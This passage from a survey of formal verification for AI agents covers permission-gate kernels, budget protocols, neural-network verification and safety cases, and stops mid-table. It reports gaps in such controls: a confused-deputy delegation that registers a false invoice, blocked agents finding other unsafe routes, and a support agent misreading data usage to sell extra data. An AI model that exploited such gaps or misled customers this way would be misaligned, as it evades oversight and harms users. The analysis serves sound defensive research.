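- the data it would use lie within the permitted scope
- the installed code passes any integrity check that the operation requires

The kernel also checks that a person has given approval where the rules require it, that nobody has stopped the execution, and that some of the tool-call quota remains. If any requirement is unmet or unresolved, the tool doesn't start.

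Lo and colleagues prove by induction that every tool call in every finite execution met all these requirements in the state just before it. The proof holds for any response from the language model, which can't alter the permissions. They also prove that a refused operation can't start later under the same identifier, and that the counters never exceed their limits.

They then searched a small version of the kernel exhaustively. Each of the eight checks passes or fails, approval is required or not, and the quotas for model calls and tool calls are each zero, one or two. That gives 2⁸ × 2 × 3 × 3 = 4,608 configurations. In each one, they tried every sequence of steps with at most two operations and two kinds of request. They found 203,712 reachable states and 314,904 transitions in total, and no violations.

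These totals combine thousands of small, separate searches, which averaged about 44 states each. All eight checks pass in only 18 of the 4,608 configurations, and six of those have a tool quota of zero, so at most 12 configurations can start a tool. In the others, the search confirms that no tool starts, which is useful but covers little variety in behaviour. The inductive proof provides most of the assurance, and the search mainly guards against mistakes in writing down the kernel.

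A search may find no violations because its checker is faulty. Lo and colleagues therefore tested the checker on ten deliberately weakened kernels, which served as positive controls. Eight each left out one of the yes/no checks, one ignored the need for human approval, and one ignored the quota. The checker rejected all ten, which shows that it can detect each kind of violation. This doesn't show that eight checks are enough, because if the designers overlooked a ninth, no variant omits it and no property covers it. So Lo and colleagues rely on a separate review to decide whether the specification captures the intended policy.

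The proof has extensive exclusions. It assumes that the code evaluating the eight checks is correct and that every effect goes through the kernel. The model omits crashes, concurrent operations, and policy changes between the check and the effect. The kernel cannot control what a tool does once it has started, so the proof does not cover a malicious tool with the right permissions.

Delegation leaves another gap, because the kernel checks a call against the permissions of the agent that makes it but not those of the agent that delegated the work. A coordinator that isn't permitted to register invoices can still ask a clerk agent to register a false one. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Lo and colleagues suggest narrowing the clerk's permissions and adding checks to the invoice service.

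The kernel was built to support Touba, a programming language for agents, but one of the kernel's proved properties does not carry over to the language. In the kernel, a person approves one particular operation with its exact arguments, whereas in Touba, approval lets a paused program continue. The program needs a new decision each time it returns to the same checkpoint, but the approval isn't tied to the operation that follows. Someone who read only that human approval was "proved" could easily miss this difference.

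Lo and colleagues also tested the real software. In one scripted test, the coordinator proposed to register an invoice directly. The runtime blocked the proposal, the registering code never ran, and the invoice register stayed empty. In a control test, the coordinator delegated to the clerk, and the register gained one entry. The control was needed because a runtime that blocked everything would also pass the first test.

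The evaluation also covered seven language models on seven business tasks, for 1,225 runs across five ways of building the agent. The gate never refused anything in Touba's runs, so they provide no evidence about how it handles a model that tries to do something it should refuse. They do show that a task can still fail with the gate in place. With GPT-4o mini, one version of Touba failed the purchasing task all five times. Approval came before the order each time, as it should, but the recorded values did not meet the conditions of the request.

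### A shared budget when replies get lost

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that share a spending limit over an unreliable network. Its main example begins with permission to make two payments. A coordinating program gives one unit of that budget to each of two workers, A and B.

1. B makes a payment with its own unit.
2. A sends a payment request, and the reply gets lost.
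3. The coordinator waits, assumes that A has failed, and takes A's unit back.
4. B receives the unit and makes another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through after all.

The system has made three payments on a budget of two, although every step looked reasonable when it happened. A longer wait wouldn't help, because when the coordinator times out, it has received no reply whether the payment failed or only the reply did. By Huang's result, it can't always determine correctly whether the payment went through.

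In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the worker's software records the unit as quarantined before sending a payment request, and a gateway accepts the request only with a signed permit for it. The unit leaves quarantine as spent if an authenticated receipt arrives. It becomes available again only if the gateway certifies that it never accepted the request and has blocked any later acceptance. Otherwise the unit stays in quarantine unless an administrator permanently writes it off. The available, in-transit, reserved, quarantined, spent and written-off units must always add up to the number issued.

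Zhu and Wang described the protocol in TLA+ and used the TLC model checker to search a version with two units, two workers and two generations of permits. TLC generated 54,477 states, of which 16,592 were distinct, and finished without finding a violation. A separate JavaScript program also reached 16,592 states. They caution that equal counts don't prove that the two programs explored the same states. Because the two programs encode the same design, both could also contain the same misunderstanding of it.

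One of the properties could hardly have failed, because the TLA+ model gives each unit exactly one location, so the total always comes out right. Zhu and Wang acknowledge this and treat the check as a test of their bookkeeping. They wrote another model, with only 21 states, in which a unit can appear in several places. It covers what happens when two branches of work merge and combine their budgets. They also confirmed that a legitimate merge is possible in this model, because otherwise any property about merges would hold trivially.

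Two weakened versions tested the checker:

| Weakened protocol | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Returns a unit to the budget after a timeout | An unsafe refund within three steps, and an uncovered payment within five |
| Accepts out-of-date budget certificates in a merge and does not check whether they overlap | Four units of budget become eight, in a sequence of six states |

The merge version removes two protections at once, so its failure does not show that each is necessary. The timeout version is more informative because many real programs would behave the same way.

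This search covers fewer states than the kernel's but goes deeper, following a single system through sequences of up to 28 steps. It includes only two units and two workers, so a fault that needs three workers would not appear. Zhu and Wang have a handwritten proof for any number of units, but they do not present the finite search as a machine check of that proof.

They also ran a prototype with real databases and killed its processes nine times at awkward moments, such as just before and just after a program saved its state. An independent program inspected the saved records and found no violation in any of ten scenarios. When they reintroduced the timeout refund fault, the program detected it. The prototype does not implement merges or transfers between databases, so the evidence for those comes only from the models and the hand proof.

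The guarantee covers only payments made through the gateway, so it does not cover a payment the agent makes directly with a credit card number. If the provider reports a lower charge than it later bills, the internal total will match the reported charges but be lower than the invoice. Zhu and Wang also do not guarantee that work gets done. After a lost reply, a unit may stay in quarantine forever, and a disconnected worker that has spent its share has to stop. They prove that this last restriction is unavoidable, because if two disconnected workers were both allowed to spend the same unassigned unit, both might spend it.

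### Exact probabilities from an estimated model

A nondeterministic model can't be used to calculate how often an agent does something, because it doesn't include probabilities. Probabilistic model checking assigns a probability to each transition and calculates the probability of an outcome by solving equations, whereas statistical model checking estimates that probability from random runs.

Take an invented agent that repairs software. Each attempt at a fix ends in success with probability a, ends with the agent giving up with probability b, or leads to another attempt. Let x be the probability that the agent eventually succeeds. It either succeeds now or is back where it started, so

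x = a + (1 − a − b)x, which gives x = a/(a + b).

With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, x is exactly 0.75. This accounts for executions of every length and requires no simulation.

The probabilities a and b are hard to obtain. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) presents a proof of concept that estimates such probabilities from how often a running agent moves between states the developer has defined. Koohestani applied it to RepairAgent, an existing agent that fixes bugs, to estimate quantities such as how likely a repair is to succeed and how many more cycles it will take. A model checker called Storm recalculates these estimates as new data arrive.

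The calculation adds no error beyond the sampling error in its inputs. Suppose a and b come from 100 attempts, of which 30 succeeded, 10 ended with the agent giving up, and 60 led to another attempt. Only the 40 attempts that ended the repair affect x, and 30 successes out of 40 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 59% to 87%. A displayed result of "0.7500" doesn't show that uncertainty. A tool that kept a range for each transition probability could return a range for x, but AgentGuard uses a single frequency for each.

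The worst case for safety is a transition that nobody has seen. Its observed frequency is zero, so the model checker treats it as impossible. In 1,000 random five-action runs of the refund agent, about four reach the state where the agent is logged in with an old approval and still has an action left. If none of those four then issues a refund, the learned model contains no violation. But four visits without a refund are compatible with a refund probability of up to 53% from that state. Koohestani states that watching an agent at run time can't prove anything about paths it has not taken.

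The method still has an advantage over counting failed runs. There is a 98% chance that at least one of the 1,000 runs reaches the dangerous state by its fourth action, and a 62% chance that at least one completes the violation. A developer gets a warning much sooner if she asks for the probability of reaching that state instead of the probability of a bad refund. But she must already know that the state is dangerous, and her model must include the variable that records whether an approval is old. Without that variable, the model merges proper refunds with improper ones.

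Koohestani uses a Markov decision process, which can leave the agent's choices open and assign probabilities only to the results of its actions. The maximum probability of a bad event in such a model is a useful worst case because it assumes the agent makes the most harmful choices. Koohestani proposes using the maximum probability of success to predict whether a repair will work. If the choices are left open, this prediction is optimistic because it assumes the agent makes the best possible choices rather than the ones it tends to make.

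### What the research has achieved so far

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and reviewed 38 studies of how people specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. Their results suggest that writing these rules is a greater obstacle than checking them.

On one benchmark, language models translated task descriptions from English into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. Wrong translations are often grammatically valid, so a verifier accepts them and proves the wrong property. The benchmark did not test safety rules for agents, and a short prohibition may be easier to translate than a whole planning problem. Still, a company that uses a language model to turn its policy into formal rules should have people check each rule, preferably by testing it on example executions that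 should pass and others that should fail.

Koomullil tested a gate whose conditions had been verified by Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs. He inserted unsafe file operations into an agent's work in a controlled environment. The gate blocked 67% of them, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden text patterns, and it blocked no legitimate deletions. It missed the 95% target he had set in advance because the conditions didn't cover some dangerous cases, even though the proofs were sound. The log of missed attacks showed which conditions needed extending, information that a classifier's misses don't usually provide. This is one company author's test of his own design, so the comparison with the list of patterns needs repeating elsewhere.

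Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task correctly. Dantas and colleagues measure this by the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without ever breaking the rule. In one study of agents handling customer transactions, enforcement blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When an action was blocked, the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed.

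Persistence explains part of this, since an agent with an independent 6% chance of getting through on each attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in twelve. Real gaps are less random. A gate that forbids deleting a record but not overwriting it with blanks will block every deletion and allow every overwrite. To support a universal claim about outcomes, the rule therefore has to describe the outcome ("no customer loses this record") and cover every action that can produce it. A gate with such a rule would stop the unsafe routes, though the agent might then complete even fewer tasks.

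Dantas and colleagues also found no work that model-checked agents over realistic long horizons. Guarantees from monitors that intervene during execution covered only single steps or short sequences. No single approach was sound, complete, scalable, and faithful to the meaning of the rules while still leaving the agent useful. The finite checks of the kernel and the budget protocol are consistent with these findings, since both kept their models very small.

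These findings are uncertain. The review rates its evidence with GRADE, a system from medical research, and seven of its nine main claims receive the lowest grade, "Very Low". Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow domains, so later work may well produce quite different numbers. The 94% and 5% figures come from a single study. The mechanism behind them is more believable than the exact values, because the same thing happens whenever a rule names particular actions and an agent can get the same result with different ones.

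### Where failures survive a proof

Distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, have a longer record of formal verification than agents do. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) read and tested the code of three systems whose developers had produced machine-checked proofs of working code. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers and others of which caused clients to receive wrong results.

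None of the bugs was in the protocols that the proofs covered, which is good evidence that verification worked where the developers applied it. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connected the verified code to the operating system, the network and the disk. Three were in the specifications, which failed to require something that users needed. Two were in the verification tools.

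An agent with a verified gate has all of these parts. The connecting layer includes the code that turns the language model's text into a structured request, the adapter that passes an approved call to an outside service, and the code that reads the service's reply. If the adapter rounds an amount, or the parser reads one of two recipient fields and the payment service reads the other, the gate approves one payment and the service makes another. The specification has the same weaknesses as the contract rule and Koomullil's file conditions. Faults in the verification tools are rarer but can invalidate every result, so developers have good reason to check that the tools reject broken versions, as Lo and colleagues did.

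The proof also reduces the remaining testing, because it narrows down where faults can be. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests aimed only at the edges of the verified code that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. For an agent, the equivalent tests would duplicate a service's replies, cut the connection in the middle of a payment, and send arguments with strange characters or very large numbers. They would then compare what the gate approved with what the outside service did.

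## Proofs about neural networks and the world an agent acts in

The proofs about gates and budgets hold for any language model, so they cannot show what a particular model will do, such as whether it will tell a manager the truth. Proving that requires proofs about the neural network itself. A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function, and for small networks researchers can prove some of its properties.

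### Bounds for every input in a region

To verify a neural network, someone specifies a region of inputs and a condition the output must meet. A program then tries to prove that the network meets the condition for every input in the region. The region might be every image in which each pixel differs from the same pixel in a given photograph by at most one brightness step. That is far too many images to try one by one, so the program calculates with sets of inputs instead.

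The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a lower and an upper bound. For example, an invented network has one input x and two neurons. Each neuron applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The neurons compute a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the output is y = a + b. The region is all x from −1 to 1.

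1. Since x lies between −1 and 1, a lies between 0 and 1.
2. Since −x also lies between −1 and 1, b lies between 0 and 1.
3. Adding the bounds, y lies between 0 and 2.

The bound of 2 proves that y never exceeds 3, but it doesn't prove that y never exceeds 1.5. That is also true, because y is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic gives the looser bound because it treats neurons a and b as unrelated and so allows both to equal 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

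Splitting the region at x = 0 solves the problem. For x from −1 to 0, a is always 0 and b is at most 1, so y is at most 1. For x from 0 to 1, b is always 0 and a is at most 1, so y is again at most 1, which completes the proof. Loose bounds can make a proof fail, but they never make a false claim look proved. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that severe over-approximation can defeat such methods, but that they work well in practice.

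Each ReLU is either on or off, so splitting on 300 of them can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Practical tools try to use bounds to determine whether most neurons are on or off, and split only on the rest.

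### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues applied their method to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs in six layers. It took five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and scored five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. The system chose the advisory with the lowest score.

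| Property | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Held on 41 networks; timed out on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | Held on 1 network; violated on 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the output is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Each held on 42 networks |
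| The output is consistent within a stated region of one network (six properties) | Four held, one was false, one timed out |

The false property in the last row concerned aircraft with a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left". The network should have output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again, but the search found an input for which it output neither. This confirmed a discrepancy also seen in simulations, and the plan was to retrain the network.

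The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be harmless. The networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, and people later judged this bias acceptable, so the error was in the property rather than the networks.

Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if all of them had gone well, the failure rate for encounters like those simulated could still be as high as two in a million by the rule of three. The proofs leave no such margin within the regions they cover, but checking the first property alone took more than four and a half days of computing in total. Katz and colleagues also calculated with rounded numbers, which they said fell short of a fully sound guarantee.

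### The 2026 verification competition

Verification of these networks has since become almost routine. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools that the organisers ran on the same sets of problems. With a limit of 116 seconds per question, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, including the ones that timed out in 2017. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. A deliberately simple tool that calculates bounds but never splits proved only 54 of the 139, which shows how often the problem in the two-neuron example occurs in practice.

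The table gives some results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. Parameters are the numbers that training sets.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advisories in stated situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of one brightness step in every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
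| Image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | The label survives small changes to the pixels | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | The controller keeps the aircraft stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |

VGGNet-16 was the largest network. The much smaller transformers were harder to verify because their attention mechanism, which language models also use, involves more complicated functions than a ReLU. That benchmark also excluded images on which verification was easy and nearly all those with known counterexamples, so 123 out of 200 is not the success rate for ordinary images.

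Other problems involved checking whether an output always rises when an input does, or comparing the outputs of two networks. All 50 problems about whether ACAS Xu outputs always rise with an input had counterexamples.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% of the test images that the label would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to two brightness steps. With a different network and a limit of eight steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

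Verification tools have faults too. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, and nobody produced a counterexample. But the competition's organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other problems as wrong or unsupported, and the designers of the transformer problems warn that their set may not expose an unsound tool. The winner's count of 123 therefore seems more reliable than ACT's 200. Ladner and colleagues list machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, so for now readers mostly have to trust the tool.

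### How far this is from a frontier language model

Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models in Dziemian and colleagues' prompt-injection competition, has about 235 billion parameters. That is about 1,700 times as many as VGGNet-16 and three million times as many as the largest vision transformer in the table.

The properties to be proved differ even more than the sizes of the networks. Each VGGNet-16 proof covers small changes to one image. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and two prompts with the same harmful purpose may not share a word. "The label stays the same" can be written as a simple inequality between output numbers, but nobody has a comparable formula for "the reply is not deceptive".

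The competition problems closest to language were about chatbots, such as recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each one into a point with 30 coordinates. They then drew the smallest box around those points and asked whether a tiny classifier gives every point in the box the right label. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662.

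A proof here covers the tiny classifier but not the language model that produces its input numbers. A new paraphrase may land outside the box, where the proof does not apply, and a counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces. So neither a proof nor a counterexample shows how the complete system will handle the next user's question.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from a network. The new classifier adds different random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy, and returns the most common label. This avoids calculating bounds through the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form.

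Suppose that a noisy copy of some image gets the label "stop sign" with probability p. If an attacker moves the image by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves too, but it still overlaps the old cloud. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the probability of "stop sign" after the move is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This stays above one half as long as r is less than

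R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Every image within distance R therefore keeps the label "stop sign", whichever direction the attacker chooses. This step is a mathematical proof and involves no sampling.

Nobody knows p, so it has to be bounded by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the label "stop sign", the 95% lower bound on p is 99.7%, by the same calculation as for 1,000 clean runs of an agent, and the radius is 2.75σ. If only 990 copies get that label, the radius falls to about 2.12σ. The result is a claim about every image within the radius, with at most a 5% chance that unlucky sampling made the radius too large. This chance applies to each image separately, so 10,000 certificates could include 500 bad ones on average. Cohen and colleagues used a stricter error rate of 0.1%, with 100,000 noisy copies per image.

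The method treats the network as a black box, so a larger network takes more compute to run but does not make the mathematics harder. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the method certified the correct label for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, shifts each value by about a third of a brightness step.

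The guarantee applies only to the voting classifier, so a developer has to deploy that classifier. An agent would have to choose each action by running on many altered copies of its instructions and taking a vote. Text also needs another kind of noise, such as randomly deleting words, and a separate proof. Even then, the certificate would cover only prompts close to a given one, so it would exclude most of the attacks people wrote in the public competitions.

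Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, offer another way to combine sampling and calculation, called conformal prediction. It supports a claim about a new input drawn at random from the same distribution, so the claim can fail if an adversary chooses the input, but the method scales better to large networks. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a method for bounding the probability that a language model produces rare harmful outputs. Most earlier certification of transformers did not address this problem because it focused on resistance to altered inputs.

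### Compact proofs

Bounding methods use little knowledge of how a network reaches its answer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used such knowledge to shorten proofs. They trained small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers and proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy over all possible inputs.

A model that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 has 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and a computer can run the model on all of them. This gives its exact accuracy, but each extra number multiplies the number of inputs by 64. A compact proof starts from an explanation of how the model works, for example that it attends most to the largest number, and uses that explanation to bound the model's accuracy on many inputs at once.

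Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small errors that the explanation did not account for. A proof has to assume these errors add up in the worst way, much as interval arithmetic assumes both neurons reach 1 together.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues extended the approach in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025) to networks that combine elements of a mathematical group. Their proof ran about three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Trying every input to a language model is so far from feasible that a proof three times faster would be infeasible too.

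### From outputs to outcomes

An ACAS Xu proof can establish that the network outputs "strong right" throughout some region of inputs, but not that the two aircraft will miss each other. That also depends on how quickly the aircraft turns, what the other aircraft does and whether the sensors are accurate. Katz and colleagues left open whether the aircraft would avoid a collision. The simulations did include the aircraft's movement, but they covered only 1.5 million encounters.

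Some problems in the 2026 competition require proofs that cover the environment as well as the neural network. One benchmark combines a controller with equations for the system it controls. The task is to prove or refute that the system, once inside a set of safe states, always stays there. This property is an inductive invariant like the one for the repaired refund agent, except that the states are positions and speeds rather than yes/no variables. The best tools proved six of the benchmark's 12 properties and refuted the rest. The tasks have two to six state variables.

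The way an agent's surroundings are modelled can weaken a proof, as in the quadrotor problem. Its designers replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to approximate them, because verification tools handle ReLUs more easily than trigonometry. A proof of stability then holds for the approximation, and it establishes nothing definite about a quadrotor without a bound on the approximation's error.

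An agent with email and a bank account has much less predictable surroundings. The output "pay invoice 512" is the same text whether the invoice is genuine or a fraudster sent it. Its effect depends on the supplier, the bank's software and whether an employee notices a mistake in time. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that, without a model of the world, people can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, although they usually want to control outcomes.

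### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call their family of approaches Guaranteed Safe AI. Its guarantees depend on a world model, a specification and a verifier.

A hypothetical warehouse robot illustrates the role of each component. The robot moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it stops in half a second after travelling 0.25 metres. In the world model, people walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The specification is that the robot never touches anyone while it is moving. A person can cover 1 metre in the time the robot takes to stop, so the robot satisfies the specification if it starts braking whenever someone comes within 1.25 metres, and the verifier only has to check this arithmetic.

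If an employee runs at 4 metres per second, the robot needs 2.25 metres, and the proof no longer guarantees her safety. A robot that stops in front of a fire exit satisfies the specification but still endangers people. An arithmetic mistake that nobody catches makes the guarantee false even when the other two components are right.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling a person's movement as a nondeterministic choice among all movements up to a speed limit, instead of predicting it. A designer can make the robot safer by raising the limit, but if the model allows people to sprint at 10 metres per second, the robot has to stop whenever anyone is within 5.25 metres and will rarely get any work done.

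Dalrymple and colleagues rate world models on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 0 means there is no world model, Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, Level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. At Level 5 no world model is needed, because the specification covers every possible world. The quadrotor's learned equations would belong near the bottom of this scale. For complicated surroundings, the group suggests that language models could write world models as readable programs, which people could then inspect.

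Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want. The robot's rule is a hand-written specification for one limited property, which puts it at Level 3 out of 7 on this scale. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely write such specifications for controllers, and acknowledge that the task is much harder for a general assistant. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the world model would need to predict what happens to people who follow the advice. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, but proving that would require a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

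### The dispute over guarantees

Proponents compare AI with other safety-critical industries. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. They want AI developers to give similar quantitative grounds for confidence once a system could do serious damage. The comparison is most convincing for narrow uses such as collision avoidance, where engineers can measure the relevant quantities. There is no similar theory of how millions of people will respond to an assistant's advice.

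The best-known critic is Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), a software developer who maintains Hypothesis, a widely used library that tests programs with randomly generated inputs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports using formal verification alongside other methods, but thinks many papers on AI substantially exaggerate what it can do.

He objects that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and the 2026 competition supports this. He adds that proofs about real numbers do not apply to networks that calculate with rounded ones. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Ladner and colleagues had to specify the exact software version for checking counterexamples, because answers very close to a boundary can change with the order of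 calculation.

Hatfield-Dodds goes too far when he calls conclusions about real numbers completely irrelevant. Rounding matters mostly when a result is close to the limit, and the problem looks solvable for small networks. PyRAT's developers say that the tool, which came third in the competition, computes bounds that account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

In Guaranteed Safe AI, the verifier can treat a large network as a black box and check each proposed output against the world model, as an execution gate checks a proposed action. Nobody has to verify the network's weights, which answers the objection about size, but the whole guarantee then depends on the world model and the specification.

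Hatfield-Dodds replies that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and why. Andrew Dickson made a similar argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and stressed that a proof about a physical system also needs accurate data about its starting condition. The refund agent's forgotten approval was a small software example of the same difficulty.

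Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. They also argue that an AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could plan reliably, and that if such planning is possible, so are sufficiently accurate world models. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a safety proof has to cover every sequence of actions the AI might try, while a dangerous plan needs only one that works. A model that predicts one sequence well may be useless for the others.

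The two sides come closest to a concrete test over DNA synthesis. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose that synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds criticises this proposal, estimating that it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a paper with Dalrymple and others, Tegmark and Omohundro accept that physics alone cannot settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. A machine could prove a much narrower property, such as that a sequence matches nothing on a list of known pathogens. That would be useful, but it would not stop someone who designed a new pathogen.

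Proponents also expect AI to reduce the work of verification, and the competition provides some evidence for this. A small team at Stony Brook University used the coding agent Claude Code to create the runner-up verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. In the main part of the competition, it settled 3,108 of 3,373 problems, against 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and the organisers marked none of its answers as wrong. The mistranslations in Dantas and colleagues' review suggest that writing specifications has not become easier to the same degree.

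Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software, but he doubts that such software can replace generally capable AI. He expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks, and he points out that people can easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take next and automatically carrying out the answer. The tool's proof would still be valid for each answer, but it would not cover the loop's effects on the world.

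## Combining test results and proofs in one safety argument

Engineers in safety-critical industries combine proofs, tests and expert judgement in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers start with one claim about the whole system, break it into smaller claims, and attach evidence and assumptions to each.

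Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, suggested that developers could use capability evaluations to argue that the systems of that time were too weak to cause a catastrophe. For much more dangerous systems, developers could argue that safeguards work, or that the system will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm. As models improve, developers therefore have to rely less on tasks that a model fails and more on its safeguards and how it will use its capabilities, which are harder to test.

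### When risks add and when evidence multiplies

Suppose the refund shop wants to claim that fewer than one execution in 1,000 pays a refund that no manager meant to approve. It has four pieces of evidence:

- a proof that the gate lets a refund through only with a current approval for that exact refund
- 10,000 test runs in which the payment service always paid what the gate had approved
- 6,000 complete runs in which the agent never misled a manager into approving a refund
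- an engineer's finding that the agent has no other way to send money

The proof adds no risk as long as its assumptions hold. By the rule of three, the two samples put upper bounds of 0.03% and 0.05% on their failure rates, each with 95% confidence. Huang shows that such bounds can be added whether or not the failures are independent, provided the bounds concern the same system and the same distribution of runs. The shortfalls in confidence also add, so the shop can claim a rate below 0.08% with 90% confidence. The engineer's finding is not quantified. If she overlooked a saved card number, the other three results are still correct, but the claim about refunds may be false.

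Bounds add when the evidence concerns different ways to fail. When several results support the same claim, we can multiply their strength only if they are independent. Suppose each of two reviews passes 90% of safe agents and 10% of unsafe ones. Passing one review divides the odds that an agent is unsafe by 9, and passing both divides them by 81 if the reviews are independent.

Now suppose both reviews start the agent with an empty memory, so they miss many of the same faults. Of the agents that pass the first review, suppose 95% of the safe ones and 60% of the unsafe ones also pass the second. The second pass then lowers the odds that the agent is unsafe by a factor of only 1.6, and the two passes together lower them by a factor of about 14. If the second review only uses the first one's results, it adds no evidence. Kaur makes the same point about scoring, that relabelling or aggregating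 a set of results can't increase the information in it. Three safety scores calculated from the same 520 prompts can't provide more evidence than the results from those prompts.

### Four checkers on 456 customer-service runs

Huang measured how much different checkers overlap on the telecom benchmark that supplied the rule about ended contracts. The recordings cover four runs of each of 114 tasks. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and GPT-4.1 played the customers.

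The benchmark's own outcome check covers the final state and whether the agent took certain required actions, so it can miss serious mistakes along the way. In one run, the agent read that a line's contract had ended, restored the line anyway and transferred the customer to a human. The run got full marks because the task required only the transfer.

A rule checker applies 20 rules to the complete log. Huang took the rules from the company's policy and troubleshooting guide, and people then audited them. The counts below exclude one rule about message formatting, which the agent broke in 452 of the 456 runs.

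The support checker checks whether the agent's own information justified what it did in two cases. An agent that tells a customer the fault is fixed must have seen a healthy diagnostic result after its last change, and an agent that sells extra data must have seen that the customer had run out. In one run, the agent twice read that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes and told the customer that plenty was left. It then charged $2 for another gigabyte, which broke none of the 20 rules.

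The last checker, a prefix monitor, is a statistical classifier that predicts from the beginning of a run whether the run will fail the outcome check. In one 107-step run that failed, it raised an alarm at the fourth step.

| Checker | Runs flagged | Running total | Flagged by this checker alone |
|---|---|---|---|
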